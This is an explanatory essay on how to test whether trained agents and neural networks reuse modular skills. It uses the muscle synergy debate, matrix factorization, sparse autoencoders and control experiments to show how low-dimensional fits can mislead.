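# Testing whether trained agents reuse modular skills, with lessons from the muscle synergy debate

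## What it means for an agent to reuse a skill, and why muscles are a useful comparison

An agent trained on many tasks may reuse the same internal routines across them, or it may have a separate solution for each task. For example, a robot arm might open both doors and drawers using a single policy, which is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into actions. Both tasks begin with closing the gripper on a handle, and the two grasps look alike on video. The network could be using one grasping routine for both tasks, or it could have one for doors and another for drawers that training happened to shape in the same way. Watching the arm cannot show which is true, because both arrangements can send identical commands to the motors.

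The difference matters when somebody changes the policy. An engineer who fixes an overly hard grip on doors also fixes it on drawers if the policy uses one routine for both, but not if it has a separate copy for each.

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether the nervous system actually contains muscle synergies. A muscle synergy is a fixed pattern of relative activation across several muscles, scaled up and down as a unit. A few synergies reproduce most of the muscle activity that researchers record in many tasks. Tresch and Jarc (2009), in *The case for and against muscle synergies*, trace the idea back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington and judge much of the evidence for it circumstantial. The debate is useful here because both sides have learned how inferring internal parts from regular behaviour can go wrong.

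### Four claims that are easy to run together

To call the door-and-drawer policy "modular" could mean any of the following, in rough order of how much they commit one to.

1. Its activity is low-dimensional: a few patterns, mixed in varying amounts, reproduce most of what the motors or the network's internal units do. The claim fails if the number of patterns required keeps climbing towards the number of motors or units as the recordings take in more tasks.
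2. The controller has separable parts, or modules. A module is a part that someone can change or remove separately and that does one identifiable job. The claim fails if, however one divides the network, damage to any part spoils all the jobs together.
3. The two tasks overlap: the same part is active, or necessary, in both. Overlap in activity fails if the parts active for doors are silent for drawers. Overlap in necessity fails if removing everything that door-opening needs leaves drawer-opening intact, and the reverse.
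4. A part is reused: it does the same job in both tasks, so that changing it has the same predicted effect in each. The claim fails if an edit that loosens the grip on doors does something unrelated to drawers, such as slowing the pull.

Duplication, where separate parts carry out the same function for different tasks, passes the first two tests. Two copies of a grasp are separable, and they keep the activity low-dimensional because they send the same commands. Only the third test distinguishes duplication from reuse. Tasks can also depend on overlapping units without reusing a skill. For example, a group of units might close the gripper for doors and steady the wrist for drawers, so switching it off would ruin both tasks.

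The four claims cannot be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. Reuse implies overlap, but low-dimensional activity is neither sufficient nor necessary for reuse. An agent with a very large stock of shared routines could reuse them and still produce arbitrarily varied activity. Bizzi and Cheung (2013), who defend synergies, accept in *The neural origin of muscle synergies* that an individual animal's synergies, counted over every behaviour, may outnumber its muscles. Recordings across all its behaviours would then not look low-dimensional.

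Some definitions merge the second and fourth claims. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of networks with modular designs, describes each module as specialised for a unique purpose, "for which it is reused consistently". It seems better to keep the two claims separate, because ordinary networks may have one property without the other. The survey cites analyses that found clustered structure in networks not designed to be modular, but it also cites Csordás and colleagues (2021), who found that networks tend not to reuse a sub-network for similar sub-tasks.

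Muscle research has an example of the step from the third claim to the fourth. Chvatal and Ting (2013), in *Common muscle synergies for balance and walking*, recorded leg muscle activity during undisturbed walking and while the floor shifted under people who were standing or walking. Most of the synergies from the standing responses also appeared in walking, which they took to suggest common neural mechanisms. But they observed only a similar pattern of output across tasks. *Shared and Task-Specific Muscle Synergies during Normal Walking and Slipping* gives another reason to expect such a pattern, which is that two tasks with a common mechanical sub-task are likely to show a common synergy. A robot has to close its gripper to open either a door or a drawer, so the shared pattern would appear whether its network held one grasping routine or two.

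### Many muscles, few goals

The synergy idea is an answer to a problem associated with Nikolai Bernstein, a Soviet physiologist whose papers reached most Western scientists in a 1967 translation. The problem is that a body has more muscles than most tasks have requirements. Loeb (2021), in *Learning to Use Muscles*, illustrates this with a computer model of the human arm that has 50 muscles and 7 degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its joints can move. A target for the fingertip fixes only three coordinates, so many patterns of muscle activity can reach it. Similarly, a child asked to "make a muscle" holds the forearm upright and then tightens the biceps and triceps together, which changes the EMG (electromyography, the recording of electrical activity in muscles) but not the posture.

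The size of the surplus is debatable. Loeb points out that people also avoid fatigue, brace against bumps and keep other joints still, and that each of these unstated requirements rules out some options. Many of the model's 50 muscles also act on joints of the hand and spine that the model treats as rigid. Similarly, if a task and its penalties leave trained agents only a few good ways to open a drawer, separately trained solutions will resemble one another even if they share no underlying skill.

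In its usual form the synergy hypothesis is a short equation:

m(t) = W c(t)

Here m(t) is a list of the activity of each of the M recorded muscles at time t. W is a table of fixed numbers with M rows and N columns. Each column is one synergy, and its entries give the relative activation of each muscle. The list c(t) gives the strength of each of the N synergies at time t. The entries of W and c(t) are usually zero or positive, because a muscle cannot have negative activity. The hypothesis is meaningful only if N is smaller than M. With 50 muscles and 5 synergies, a controller would set 5 numbers at each moment instead of 50.

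For example, suppose two synergies, (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), control three muscles. Strengths of 2 and 1 give muscle activity of (2, 1.5, 1). No choice of strengths activates the middle muscle alone, because each synergy also activates one of the other muscles. If the nervous system had only these two synergies, it could not make a movement that required the middle muscle alone unless something other than the strengths changed.

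Researchers estimate W and c from recordings by factorization, which approximates the recorded activity as a few patterns multiplied by their strengths over time. They usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in the recordings that the patterns reproduce. The rest is the residual. A good fit is weak evidence of where W comes from. Loeb gives the example of a piano, which has 88 independent keys. An analysis of one composition would find far fewer recurring patterns than keys because of how the music was written, not because the keys are linked. A second piece in a different musical key and genre would add many more patterns.

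### Three accounts of the same regularities

Bizzi and Cheung hold that W exists physically. On their account, groups of interneurons in the spinal cord each impose a fixed pattern on the muscles, and the motor cortex selects and combines these groups. The main support for the spinal groups comes from experiments that stimulate the cord directly. Factorizations of frog jumping, swimming, walking, kicking and wiping suggest that some synergies serve several behaviours and others only one or a few. This arrangement makes the animal's search smaller, because any single task has fewer strengths to set than muscles to control. Bizzi and Cheung accept that stretch reflexes act on individual muscles, that people can learn to control single motor units, and that limb mechanics can also couple muscles.

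The main worry about this account is mechanical coupling. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012) used cadavers and computer models in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies* to show how synergies could appear in recordings when nothing controls the muscles in groups. Part of Bizzi and Cheung's reply is a comparison of dimensions. In Kutch and Valero-Cuevas's model of a leg with 14 muscles, the requirements of producing forces in 16 directions left muscle patterns of about seven dimensions, whereas studies of human walking and running find four or five synergies. Bizzi and Cheung suggest that something beyond the task may be limiting the muscle patterns. However, the tasks are different, and they claim only that the comparison is consistent with their view.

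The second account needs no stored patterns. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan assume that the motor system approximates the best possible feedback controller for each task, meaning the one with the lowest expected cost in errors and effort. Each state of the body then has an expected future cost, assuming the best control from that point on. A chance deviation is redundant if it leaves this cost unchanged. For a broad class of systems, they show that the optimal correction depends on the slope of the expected cost at the displaced state. Where the slope is zero, the controller does nothing. A correction there would have no benefit, and it would take effort and add noise, because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command.

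Coordination follows directly from this. If a task requires only that two quantities, each with its own control signal, add up to a target, the best corrections are equal, since only an error in the sum matters. Anyone who recorded the two signals would find one pattern where there could have been two, and might call it a synergy. If the task instead requires the two quantities to match, the best corrections are equal and opposite. The coupling changes with the task, which a stored W would not do. The companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), presents experiments on a range of motor tasks in support of the theory. There is also evidence from single muscles. Tresch and Jarc describe a 2009 experiment in which Valero-Cuevas, Venkadesan and Todorov recorded nearly every muscle that acts on the index finger. Muscle activity varied more in directions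 that left the fingertip force unchanged than in directions that altered it, and a small set of synergies explained the variation poorly.

Loeb rejects both accounts as descriptions of mechanism. Engineers' methods for computing optimal feedback have no known counterpart in neural circuits. He thinks people learn programs by trial and error, keep the ones that are good enough, and recall them later. For a task that falls between two known ones, people use a weighted mixture of the stored programs. Unlike a synergy, a stored program produces a useful movement by itself.

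The simulation behind this view has an arm with six muscles and spinal circuitry with 438 adjustable settings, which start at random values. Trial and error always found settings that produced acceptable reaches, but different random starts led to very different solutions. When the model learned a second target by modifying its solution for the first, a mixture of the two solutions reached targets in between, but mixing was unreliable when it learned the second target from a new random start. Loeb notes that synergies might describe the resulting muscle patterns efficiently, although the system had no such synergies before training.

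That last point counts against inborn synergies, but less strongly against learned ones, and for a network that starts from random weights, only what exists after training matters. Loeb and his opponents also disagree less than he suggests. He writes that nobody has proposed a mechanism for learning synergies from scratch, but Bizzi and Cheung suggest, though only in outline, that infants may acquire new ones through associative or supervised learning.

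The three are hard to separate experimentally. Loeb, de Rugy and Carroll had people produce forces with the wrist after a procedure had temporarily weakened one muscle by 15 to 73 percent. An optimal controller with an updated model of the body would have redistributed the work among the muscles. Instead, over 750 to 800 trials, the subjects scaled up their old pattern of muscle activity. Loeb reads this as habit but grants that fixed synergies would explain it equally well.

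Tresch and Jarc say the synergy hypothesis is hard to falsify, because if someone activates a muscle outside its synergy, a defender can attribute this to another pathway that bypasses the synergies. They suggest that researchers analyse variability over many more behaviours, compare how easily people learn tasks that fall inside and outside their existing synergies, and check whether the activity and connections of neurons match the patterns in the muscles. All three approaches have counterparts for trained networks.

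The dispute continues. *Optimality and modularity in human movement*, a book chapter, treats stored synergies and continuous optimisation as extreme positions and seeks a middle one using David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the hardware it runs on. Scano (2026), in *From motor primitives to context-dependent coordination*, argues that synergies are emergent patterns that depend on a person's experience and emotional state, though he treats W as roughly stable as a first approximation.

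Each account has a counterpart in the robot arm. A stored synergy corresponds to a single grasping module that both tasks use. Under optimal feedback control, the two grasps would be alike because of the handles and the gripper, whatever the network contains. Loeb's account suggests a third case that is easy to mistake for reuse, in which the network has two programs whose outputs share components because training built the drawer program by adapting the door program.

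### Policies, reinforcement learning and transformers

A policy built as a neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier units, and adjustable weights set how strongly one unit affects another. Activations change from moment to moment, while the weights stay fixed after training. Low-dimensionality is a claim about activations, whereas claims about modules concern the machinery that produces them. Testing claims about modules usually requires an intervention such as ablation, which means switching off chosen parts and measuring what is lost.

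In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that actions leading to more reward over time become more likely. The reward depends only on behaviour unless the designer adds a term for internal structure, so an agent with one grasping routine earns the same reward as an agent with two equally good copies. Some designers build separate skills into the agent. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, as Pfeiffer and colleagues describe it, an agent can follow different sequences of modular policies, known as options, when tasks involve similar sub-goals in different orders.

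Transformers are the networks behind most current language models, and they can also serve as policies. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Every layer first applies attention, which copies information between tokens. Attention compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others, and the better the match, the more of the other token's "value" it copies to the first. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention and the feed-forward network both add their results to the token's running list through residual connections (unrelated to the residual of a factorization). Heads, feed-forward units and the running list are candidates for the "parts" that two tasks might share.

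### Where the comparison with muscles may fail

Physiologists record only some muscles some of the time, and surface electrodes tend to miss the deep ones. No animal performs the same movement twice from exactly the same state. But a researcher with access to a network can read every activation, restore an earlier state, change one number and run the policy again. Questions that have stayed open for decades in frogs and people may therefore take only an afternoon to answer in a robot policy.

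A network also lacks the inherited spinal circuits that form part of the case for stored synergies in animals. A policy trained from random weights starts with only the structure its designers chose, so evidence that frogs have spinal modules is no reason to expect modules in a transformer. Networks also have no obvious counterpart to the single muscle. Physiologists can use anatomy to decide what to count, but the natural part of a network might be a unit, an attention head, or a pattern spread across thousands of units.

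The body's role in the muscle debate applies only partly to trained agents. A policy that drives a robot or a simulated limb faces mechanical constraints much like an animal's, and these can create apparent synergies in the same way. A language model has no limb, but its tasks still restrict which outputs are acceptable. The problem remains even with complete access to an agent's internals, because a perfect recording of two duplicate grasping routines would show the same few patterns in the motor commands as a recording of one shared routine. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to change the part that closes the gripper on doors and check whether the agent's grasp on drawers changes too.

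## Breaking recorded activity into a few components

Most evidence for muscle synergies comes from factorizing EMG, and researchers can do the same with the motor commands of a trained policy. EMG needs some preparation first, because the raw signal swings above and below zero. Researchers filter out noise, make every value positive, smooth the result and put the muscles on a common scale. They then arrange the numbers in a data matrix X, with one row per muscle and one column per moment. If the strengths c(t) from every moment stand side by side in a second matrix, C, the equation m(t) = W c(t) becomes

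X ≈ WC

The standard method is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which finds matrices W and C, with no negative entries, that make the squared difference between X and WC small.

1. Choose the number of synergies, N, and fill W and C with random positive numbers.
2. Keep W fixed. Multiply each entry of C by the matching entry of WᵀX, divided by the matching entry of WᵀWC. (Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.)
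3. Keep C fixed. Multiply each entry of W by the matching entry of XCᵀ, divided by the matching entry of WCCᵀ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung devised this update rule. Each ratio compares the data with the current reconstruction, so an entry grows where the reconstruction is too small and shrinks where it is too large. Multiplying by a positive ratio never makes an entry negative. Suppose W contains the synergies (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the three muscles' activity at some moment is (3, 5, 2). If both strengths start at 1, the first update changes them to about 2.67 and 2.33, the second to about 2.78 and 2.23, and later updates approach the exact answer of 3 and 2.

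The algorithm does not choose N. Researchers run it with one synergy, then two, and so on, and calculate the explained variance each time:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared activity)

By convention, researchers often choose the smallest N that explains more than 90 percent of the variance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed extraction methods in *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis* and found thresholds from 80 to 95 percent. Other researchers choose the point where the curve of explained variance bends. Some also set a minimum for each muscle, because the total can be high even when the synergies reproduce one muscle's activity badly.

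Principal component analysis (PCA) is the main alternative. It usually starts by subtracting each muscle's average. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA needs no random start, and adding a third component leaves the first two unchanged, whereas NMF may rearrange all of them. But components can have negative entries, and there is no physiological reason for synergies to be at right angles. If a recording used (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) equally, PCA would return patterns proportional to (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), neither of which is one of the original synergies.

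### Different modules from the same data

A different problem with NMF is that several sets of synergies can fit the data equally well. Suppose a controller has the synergies (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and always mixes them in ratios between 1:2 and 2:1. The pattern (2, 3, 1) is two parts of the first synergy and one part of the second, and the pattern (1, 3, 2) reverses these amounts. If the true strengths are x and y, these two patterns reproduce the same activity with strengths of (2x − y)/3 and (2y − x)/3. Neither strength is negative within that range of ratios, so the new pair also explains 100 percent of the variance.

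This ambiguity can reverse a conclusion about whether two tasks share components. Suppose the three muscles are motors in the robot arm, opening a door always uses the 2:1 mixture, and opening a drawer always uses the 1:2 mixture.

| Extracted patterns | Strengths for the door | Strengths for the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

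Both tasks use both patterns in the first pair, while each task has its own pattern in the second. The recordings are identical either way, but the two pairs imply different results if a pattern is removed. If the first pair were real modules, removing (1, 1, 0) would silence the first motor in both tasks. If the second pair were real modules, removing (2, 3, 1) would stop the arm from opening doors without affecting drawers.

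More varied recordings can help distinguish the two pairs. A single moment with only the first two motors active would rule out the second pair, because both of its patterns include the third motor. But a controller that always mixes its synergies may never produce such a moment. Chen and colleagues recommend running NMF from several random starts, since it can get stuck at a poor solution. That would not show which pair is right here, because both fit perfectly.

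### What factorization finds in animals and people

Despite these problems, factorization gives broadly similar results across many species and movements. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics*, a 2013 review, describes early work in which a small set of synergies accounted for many of the reflexes frogs make when the skin of a hindlimb is touched. A later study of kicks in different directions found a few synergies, each with its own fixed time course, whose strengths were directly related to the movement of the leg. D'Avella and Bizzi then extended the analysis to other natural behaviours and found the mixture of shared and specific synergies described earlier.

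Chen and colleagues give four to six synergies as typical for posture, walking and arm movements in healthy people, although the number ranges from two to six across studies of walking alone. Tasks usually share only some of their synergies. Chvatal and Ting found some synergies common to balance and walking and others specific to walking, and they attributed such differences to the mechanical demands of each task. Another study in the survey found that people recruited an additional synergy when their balance was unstable.

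It is hard to tell from such results which parts of a pattern belong to which task. O'Reilly and Delis (2024), in *Dissecting muscle synergies in the task space*, point out that standard factorization ignores the task, so one synergy can mix coordination common to all tasks with coordination specific to one task. They instead measure how much information pairs of muscles carry about a task variable, such as heel position. In one recording of a person turning while walking, NMF gave little weight to the muscles that bend and straighten the knee, but the new measure gave them a central role.

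Chen and colleagues conclude that synergies are stable only under some conditions. The patterns tend to recur when researchers use standardised recordings or average over several movements. The number of synergies is less dependable. One study found that it was not repeatable even within the same person, partly because the electrodes had moved between sessions. The synergies also depend on how researchers process the recordings. In a study of 135 runners that compared 225 combinations of processing and factorization methods, how the researchers scaled each muscle's signal affected the synergies more than how heavily they smoothed it.

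The choice of muscles and movements also affects the results. Recording fewer muscles tends to inflate explained variance. In a simulation of reaching, an analysis of 32 muscles needed one more synergy than an analysis of 12 to fit equally well, although the main synergies were almost identical. In another study, sampling fewer reaching directions changed the synergies. Chen and colleagues chose representative studies rather than reviewing the literature systematically, so their examples can't be used to estimate how often synergies fail to replicate. They also warn that the residual may not be just noise even when the fit exceeds 90 percent, and Barradas and colleagues found that it can carry information about the movement.

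Full access to a trained policy removes the problems with electrodes, but a researcher still has to choose the tasks, the scaling and the threshold.

### A good fit can still miss the target

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2013), in *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?*, tested whether a good fit to muscle activity also means good task performance by measuring errors in both. Six men pushed against a device with one wrist held still, aiming a cursor at 16 targets around a circle, while the researchers recorded activity from five wrist muscles. From these recordings, they estimated the direction and strength of each muscle's pull. In a second block of trials, the cursor followed the force calculated from muscle activity instead of the measured force. The researchers therefore knew exactly how any pattern of activity would move the cursor, including a pattern rebuilt from synergies.

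Four synergies explained 95 percent of the variance, which would easily pass the usual threshold. But with the rebuilt activity, the cursor missed the targets by an average of 13.5 percent of the target distance, compared with 3.6 percent for the original activity. A single synergy explained about 50 percent of the variance but left the cursor at the centre of the screen, because it activated all the muscles at their average levels and their pulls cancelled out.

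Small errors in muscle activity can become large errors in the task because the forces of opposing muscles partly cancel. For example, suppose two opposing muscles pull with forces of 10 and 8, for a net force of 2. A reconstruction that gives 9.5 and 8.5 explains 99.7 percent of the variance, but its net force is only 1, half of what the task requires. In the experiment, the reconstructions consistently fell short of the targets because they activated opposing muscles together too much.

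Some of this error may arise because NMF fitted the strengths to muscle activity, whereas a nervous system with the same synergies could choose strengths that hit the targets. De Rugy and colleagues note that earlier simulations of walking worked only after researchers had fine-tuned the strengths in this way. The result therefore shows that explained variance is a poor measure of whether the extracted activity could perform the task, but not that four synergies are too few to control a wrist. Control-subspace inactivation, which runs a policy with its commands restricted to a few extracted components, is a better test because the policy can react to its errors.

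De Rugy and colleagues then asked whether factorization would find synergies in a system that had none. For each man's wrist, they computed the muscle activity that would reach every target while keeping the sum of the squared activations low. The calculation set each muscle's activation separately, yet factorizing its output gave results close to those from the real recordings, with no significant difference in aiming error and only a slightly lower explained variance. Six subjects are too few to rule out small differences, but the broad similarity shows that a good low-dimensional fit does not require a controller made of synergies.

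The wrist has few redundant muscles, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a model of the elbow and forearm with 13 muscles. Four synergies explained 94 percent of the variance, similar to published results from people, but movements built from them missed the targets by 14.6 percent of the distance. It took six synergies to bring the error below 5 percent. When the researchers analysed only eight of the 13 muscles, a set with many similar muscles gave a better fit than a more varied set, but a much larger aiming error, which stayed above 30 percent however many synergies they used.

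The number of synergies also depended on the range of the task. With 13 muscles pulling in arbitrary directions, optimal activity needed four synergies to reach 90 percent for targets in two dimensions and nine for targets in three. The control method was the same in both cases, so a change in the number of components does not necessarily mean that a controller has gained or lost modules.

### Simulated hands and bodies

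Researchers have also factorized the commands of policies that control simulated muscles. In *MyoDex*, Caggiano, Dasari and Kumar (2023) used reinforcement learning to control a model hand with 39 muscles in 57 tasks, such as drinking from a cup and using a hammer. They trained one policy, also called MyoDex, on 14 of the tasks together. For comparison, they trained a separate "expert" on each task, and a "student" network to imitate the 14 experts. They then ran NMF on the muscle activity from each task.

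Twelve synergies explained more than 80 percent of the variance in MyoDex's activity, whereas the experts' activity required more than 20 synergies. The researchers also extracted 12 synergies from each task and compared them between tasks, counting two as similar if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. This measure is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions and 0 when they have no muscles in common. On average, two tasks shared 5.6 synergies in MyoDex, 1.9 in the experts and 1.7 in the student.

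Caggiano and colleagues interpret this as evidence that MyoDex learned coordination it could reuse, but the comparison policies give reason for caution. The experts were separate networks, so they could not have reused any internal part, yet their tasks still had about two synergies in common. Some similarity therefore comes from the shared hand, similar tasks or chance. The student was a single network, but its tasks had no more synergies in common than those of the separate experts it imitated. The count seems to depend on the commands a policy produces, regardless of which parts of the network produce them. The threshold is also lenient. The door and drawer patterns from the earlier example, (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), have a cosine similarity of 0.93 and would count as one shared synergy.

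The number of synergies needed to reproduce MyoDex's activity well fell and then rose during training. After 2,500 iterations, it was more than 12. At 12,500 iterations, 12 synergies explained more than 90 percent of the variance, but by 37,500 the number needed had risen again. The researchers suggest that the policy first found general solutions and later developed specialised ones. The policy saved at 2,500 iterations eventually transferred to the most tasks, although its activity was less compact than at 12,500. With further training, it learned 56 of the 57 tasks, though slowly. The policy from 37,500 iterations learned some tasks almost at once but only 35 in total.

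According to *SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026), Chai and Hayashibe (2020) reported that synergies became more pronounced as simulated agents learned to walk or run. Their measure, the "synergy level", is the average explained variance over every possible number of components, so it is high when the first few components explain most of the movement. It avoids choosing a threshold, but Tanaka and colleagues, who use it to judge demonstrations for robots, found that a demonstration in which nothing moves could score highly. They added a term that rewards variation. A rising synergy level could likewise mean that an agent has learned a steadier gait without forming any new module.

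A much larger simulation seems at first to contradict these results. In *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained 50 policies to walk with a 700-muscle body. Some policies only had to copy a recorded walk, while others also had to save power or match EMG from ten muscles. In PCA, the variance in muscle activity was spread over many components, whereas the first component of the joint angles explained about half of their variance.

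But Wei and colleagues turned each policy's entire recording into a single data point before running PCA. Their components therefore describe how the 50 policies differ from one another, not how many patterns any one policy uses, so a single policy's commands might still be low-dimensional. The analysis does show that very different muscle activity can produce almost the same walk, so similar behaviour is weak evidence even of similar muscle commands. Policies that only copied the movement had an average correlation of 0.48 with the measured EMG, compared with 0.97 for those trained to match the EMG, although both groups moved their joints in nearly the same way.

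### Sparse autoencoders

The counterpart of NMF for transformers is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to reproduce the activations of a larger one. NMF itself is unsuitable because a transformer's activations can be negative. If h is the list of activations for one token, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z contains the strength of each of the SAE's "features", which is zero or positive, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each column of W_dec is the pattern for one feature, so W_dec corresponds to W and z to c(t). The two b terms are constant offsets, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features low. Whereas NMF describes a whole recording with a few components, an SAE may have thousands of features,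 together called its dictionary, but uses only a few at a time.

When the same feature is active in two tasks, the evidence that they share part of the model is only as reliable as the dictionary the feature comes from. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but many features recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

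Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Individual unstable features differed between seeds, but as a group they covered much the same subspace (the set of activations that can be built by mixing them), so they were not simply noise. This is the three-muscle problem on a larger scale, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) cover the same plane as (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2).

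Changes to training can make SAEs from different seeds agree more. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports this for SAEs with about 65,000 features trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. But agreement does not prove that the features belong to the model. The same paper attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, to starting the runs from the same values. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, uses a useful safeguard: it compares the match between seeds with the match between two random dictionaries. A sensible description of a feature is not enough either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs gave plausible-looking features even for transformers with random weights.

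Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that no size gives a definitive set. In one of their examples, a feature for base64 text splits in a larger SAE into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the larger one's features represented new concepts. It also describes "absorption", in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. An SAE with a separate feature for "Lily" may have another for all female names except Lily. Similarly, a robot policy might use one grasping routine for every handle, but if the SAE had a separate feature for drawers, absorption could make the routine look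 as if it excluded them.

SAEs also leave a residual, which researchers call "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of this error and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, but it still contributed to the harm done when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction. A 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, attributes the residual partly to structure that does not suit a sparse dictionary and partly to imperfect training, which can, for example, leave features that never activate.

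The patterns an SAE misses also depend on its training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller residual on that text than general-purpose SAEs did, and the residual had less linear structure. The general-purpose SAEs had therefore missed patterns that a dictionary could have represented. If two specialised tasks both relied on one of these patterns, comparing their active features would not reveal that they shared it.

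## Checking the method on systems whose control is known

Nobody knows what a frog's real synergies are, or whether it has any, so researchers can't check the extracted synergies against them. But they can run the same analysis on a system they have built or simulated. In a negative control, they leave out modules, for example by giving every muscle its own independent controller. If the analysis still finds synergies, then finding them in an animal is weak evidence that the animal has them. In a positive control, researchers build in known modules, which the analysis should recover. A method has to pass both controls, because one that found four synergies in every system would still give the right number for any system with four.

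NMF returns as many patterns as the researcher asks for, whatever the data, so in practice "finding no modules" means that the fit stays poor until there are nearly as many patterns as muscles.

One negative control keeps the body and the task and changes only the controller. Shuffling each muscle's recording separately is easier but less strict, because it removes any modules along with every relation between muscles that the skeleton or the task imposes. If real recordings need fewer components than shuffled ones, this shows only that the muscles' activity is related, which nobody disputes.

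### Six muscles with nothing in common but a limb

In a strict control of this kind, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas assumed that each muscle resists stretching independently of the others. A small made-up limb shows why synergies still appear.

Suppose the limb has two joints and six muscles in three opposing pairs. One pair crosses the first joint, one crosses the second, and one crosses both. Somebody pushes the limb, which rotates the joints by small amounts x and y. If all the muscles have equal leverage, they stretch by

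x, −x, y, −y, x + y, −(x + y)

where a negative number means that the muscle gets shorter. The general rule for small movements is

s = Rq

Here s lists the stretch of each muscle, q lists the joint rotations, and R is a table of each muscle's leverage at each joint. In this limb, R has six rows but only two columns.

Suppose each muscle has its own controller, which senses only that muscle's stretch and sets the muscle's activity equal to it. The six controllers never communicate, but their outputs depend on only two quantities, x and y. Every pattern they can produce is x times (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1) plus y times (0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1), so two principal components would explain 100 percent of the variance.

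Muscles can only pull, so a more realistic controller does nothing when its muscle shortens. This replaces the negative numbers with zeros, which is called rectification. Rotating only the first joint by 1 now produces (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), while rotating it by −1 produces (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). These patterns are no longer opposites, so a single component cannot reproduce both by changing sign. If the pushes cover every combination of rotations of the same overall size, two components explain 84 percent of the variance, three explain 92 percent and four explain 99.7 percent. A researcher using a 90 percent threshold would therefore report three synergies, even though the limb has none.

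### Cadaver fingers and a model leg

Muscles in real limbs have unequal leverage, so Kutch and Valero-Cuevas measured its effects in cadaver arms. They tied the seven tendons of the index finger to computer-controlled motors that kept a tension of 5 newtons on each tendon. An experimenter then moved the fingertip at random around its workspace while the apparatus recorded how far each tendon slid. From these measurements, the researchers calculated the EMG that each muscle would have produced if it had resisted stretch independently of the others. Two components explained more than 80 percent of the variance in the calculated EMG for every finger and posture they examined.

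They repeated the calculation for a computer model of a leg with 44 muscles, moving the foot 10 centimetres in each of 16 directions. Five components explained more than 80 percent of the variance in muscle activity. In other postures, the same five explained more than 80 percent of the variance of every muscle over large parts of the leg's range. These components came from 44 controllers with no part in common, although many researchers take the reappearance of synergies in new postures as a sign that the nervous system stores them. The results changed little whether activity rose with stretch in a straight line, exponentially or along an S-shaped curve.

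To check whether the same result appears without the stretch caused by limb movement, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas clamped the fingertip to a force sensor and pulled the seven tendons in all 128 on-off combinations, holding each for three seconds. They measured how much force each tendon adds at the fingertip, then worked out every pattern of muscle activity that would produce a given force. When they pooled all the solutions for 16 directions, two components again explained more than 80 percent of the variance. No controller had chosen these patterns, since the pool contained every option open to any nervous system. Two components for seven muscles is a ratio of 0.29, close to published ratios for human reaching (five synergies for 19 muscles) and cat posture (four for 15).

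The result was weaker in the leg, where 14 muscles needed seven components, the number Bizzi and Cheung cite in their reply. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas accept that mechanics alone would not predict very low-dimensional activity when a leg pushes against something fixed. They propose two remedies. Researchers could build a mechanical model of each experiment and look for structure it does not predict, or they could have people produce forces of every possible magnitude and direction, so that the possible muscle patterns fill the whole space. The second experiment might be too long and tiring to run.

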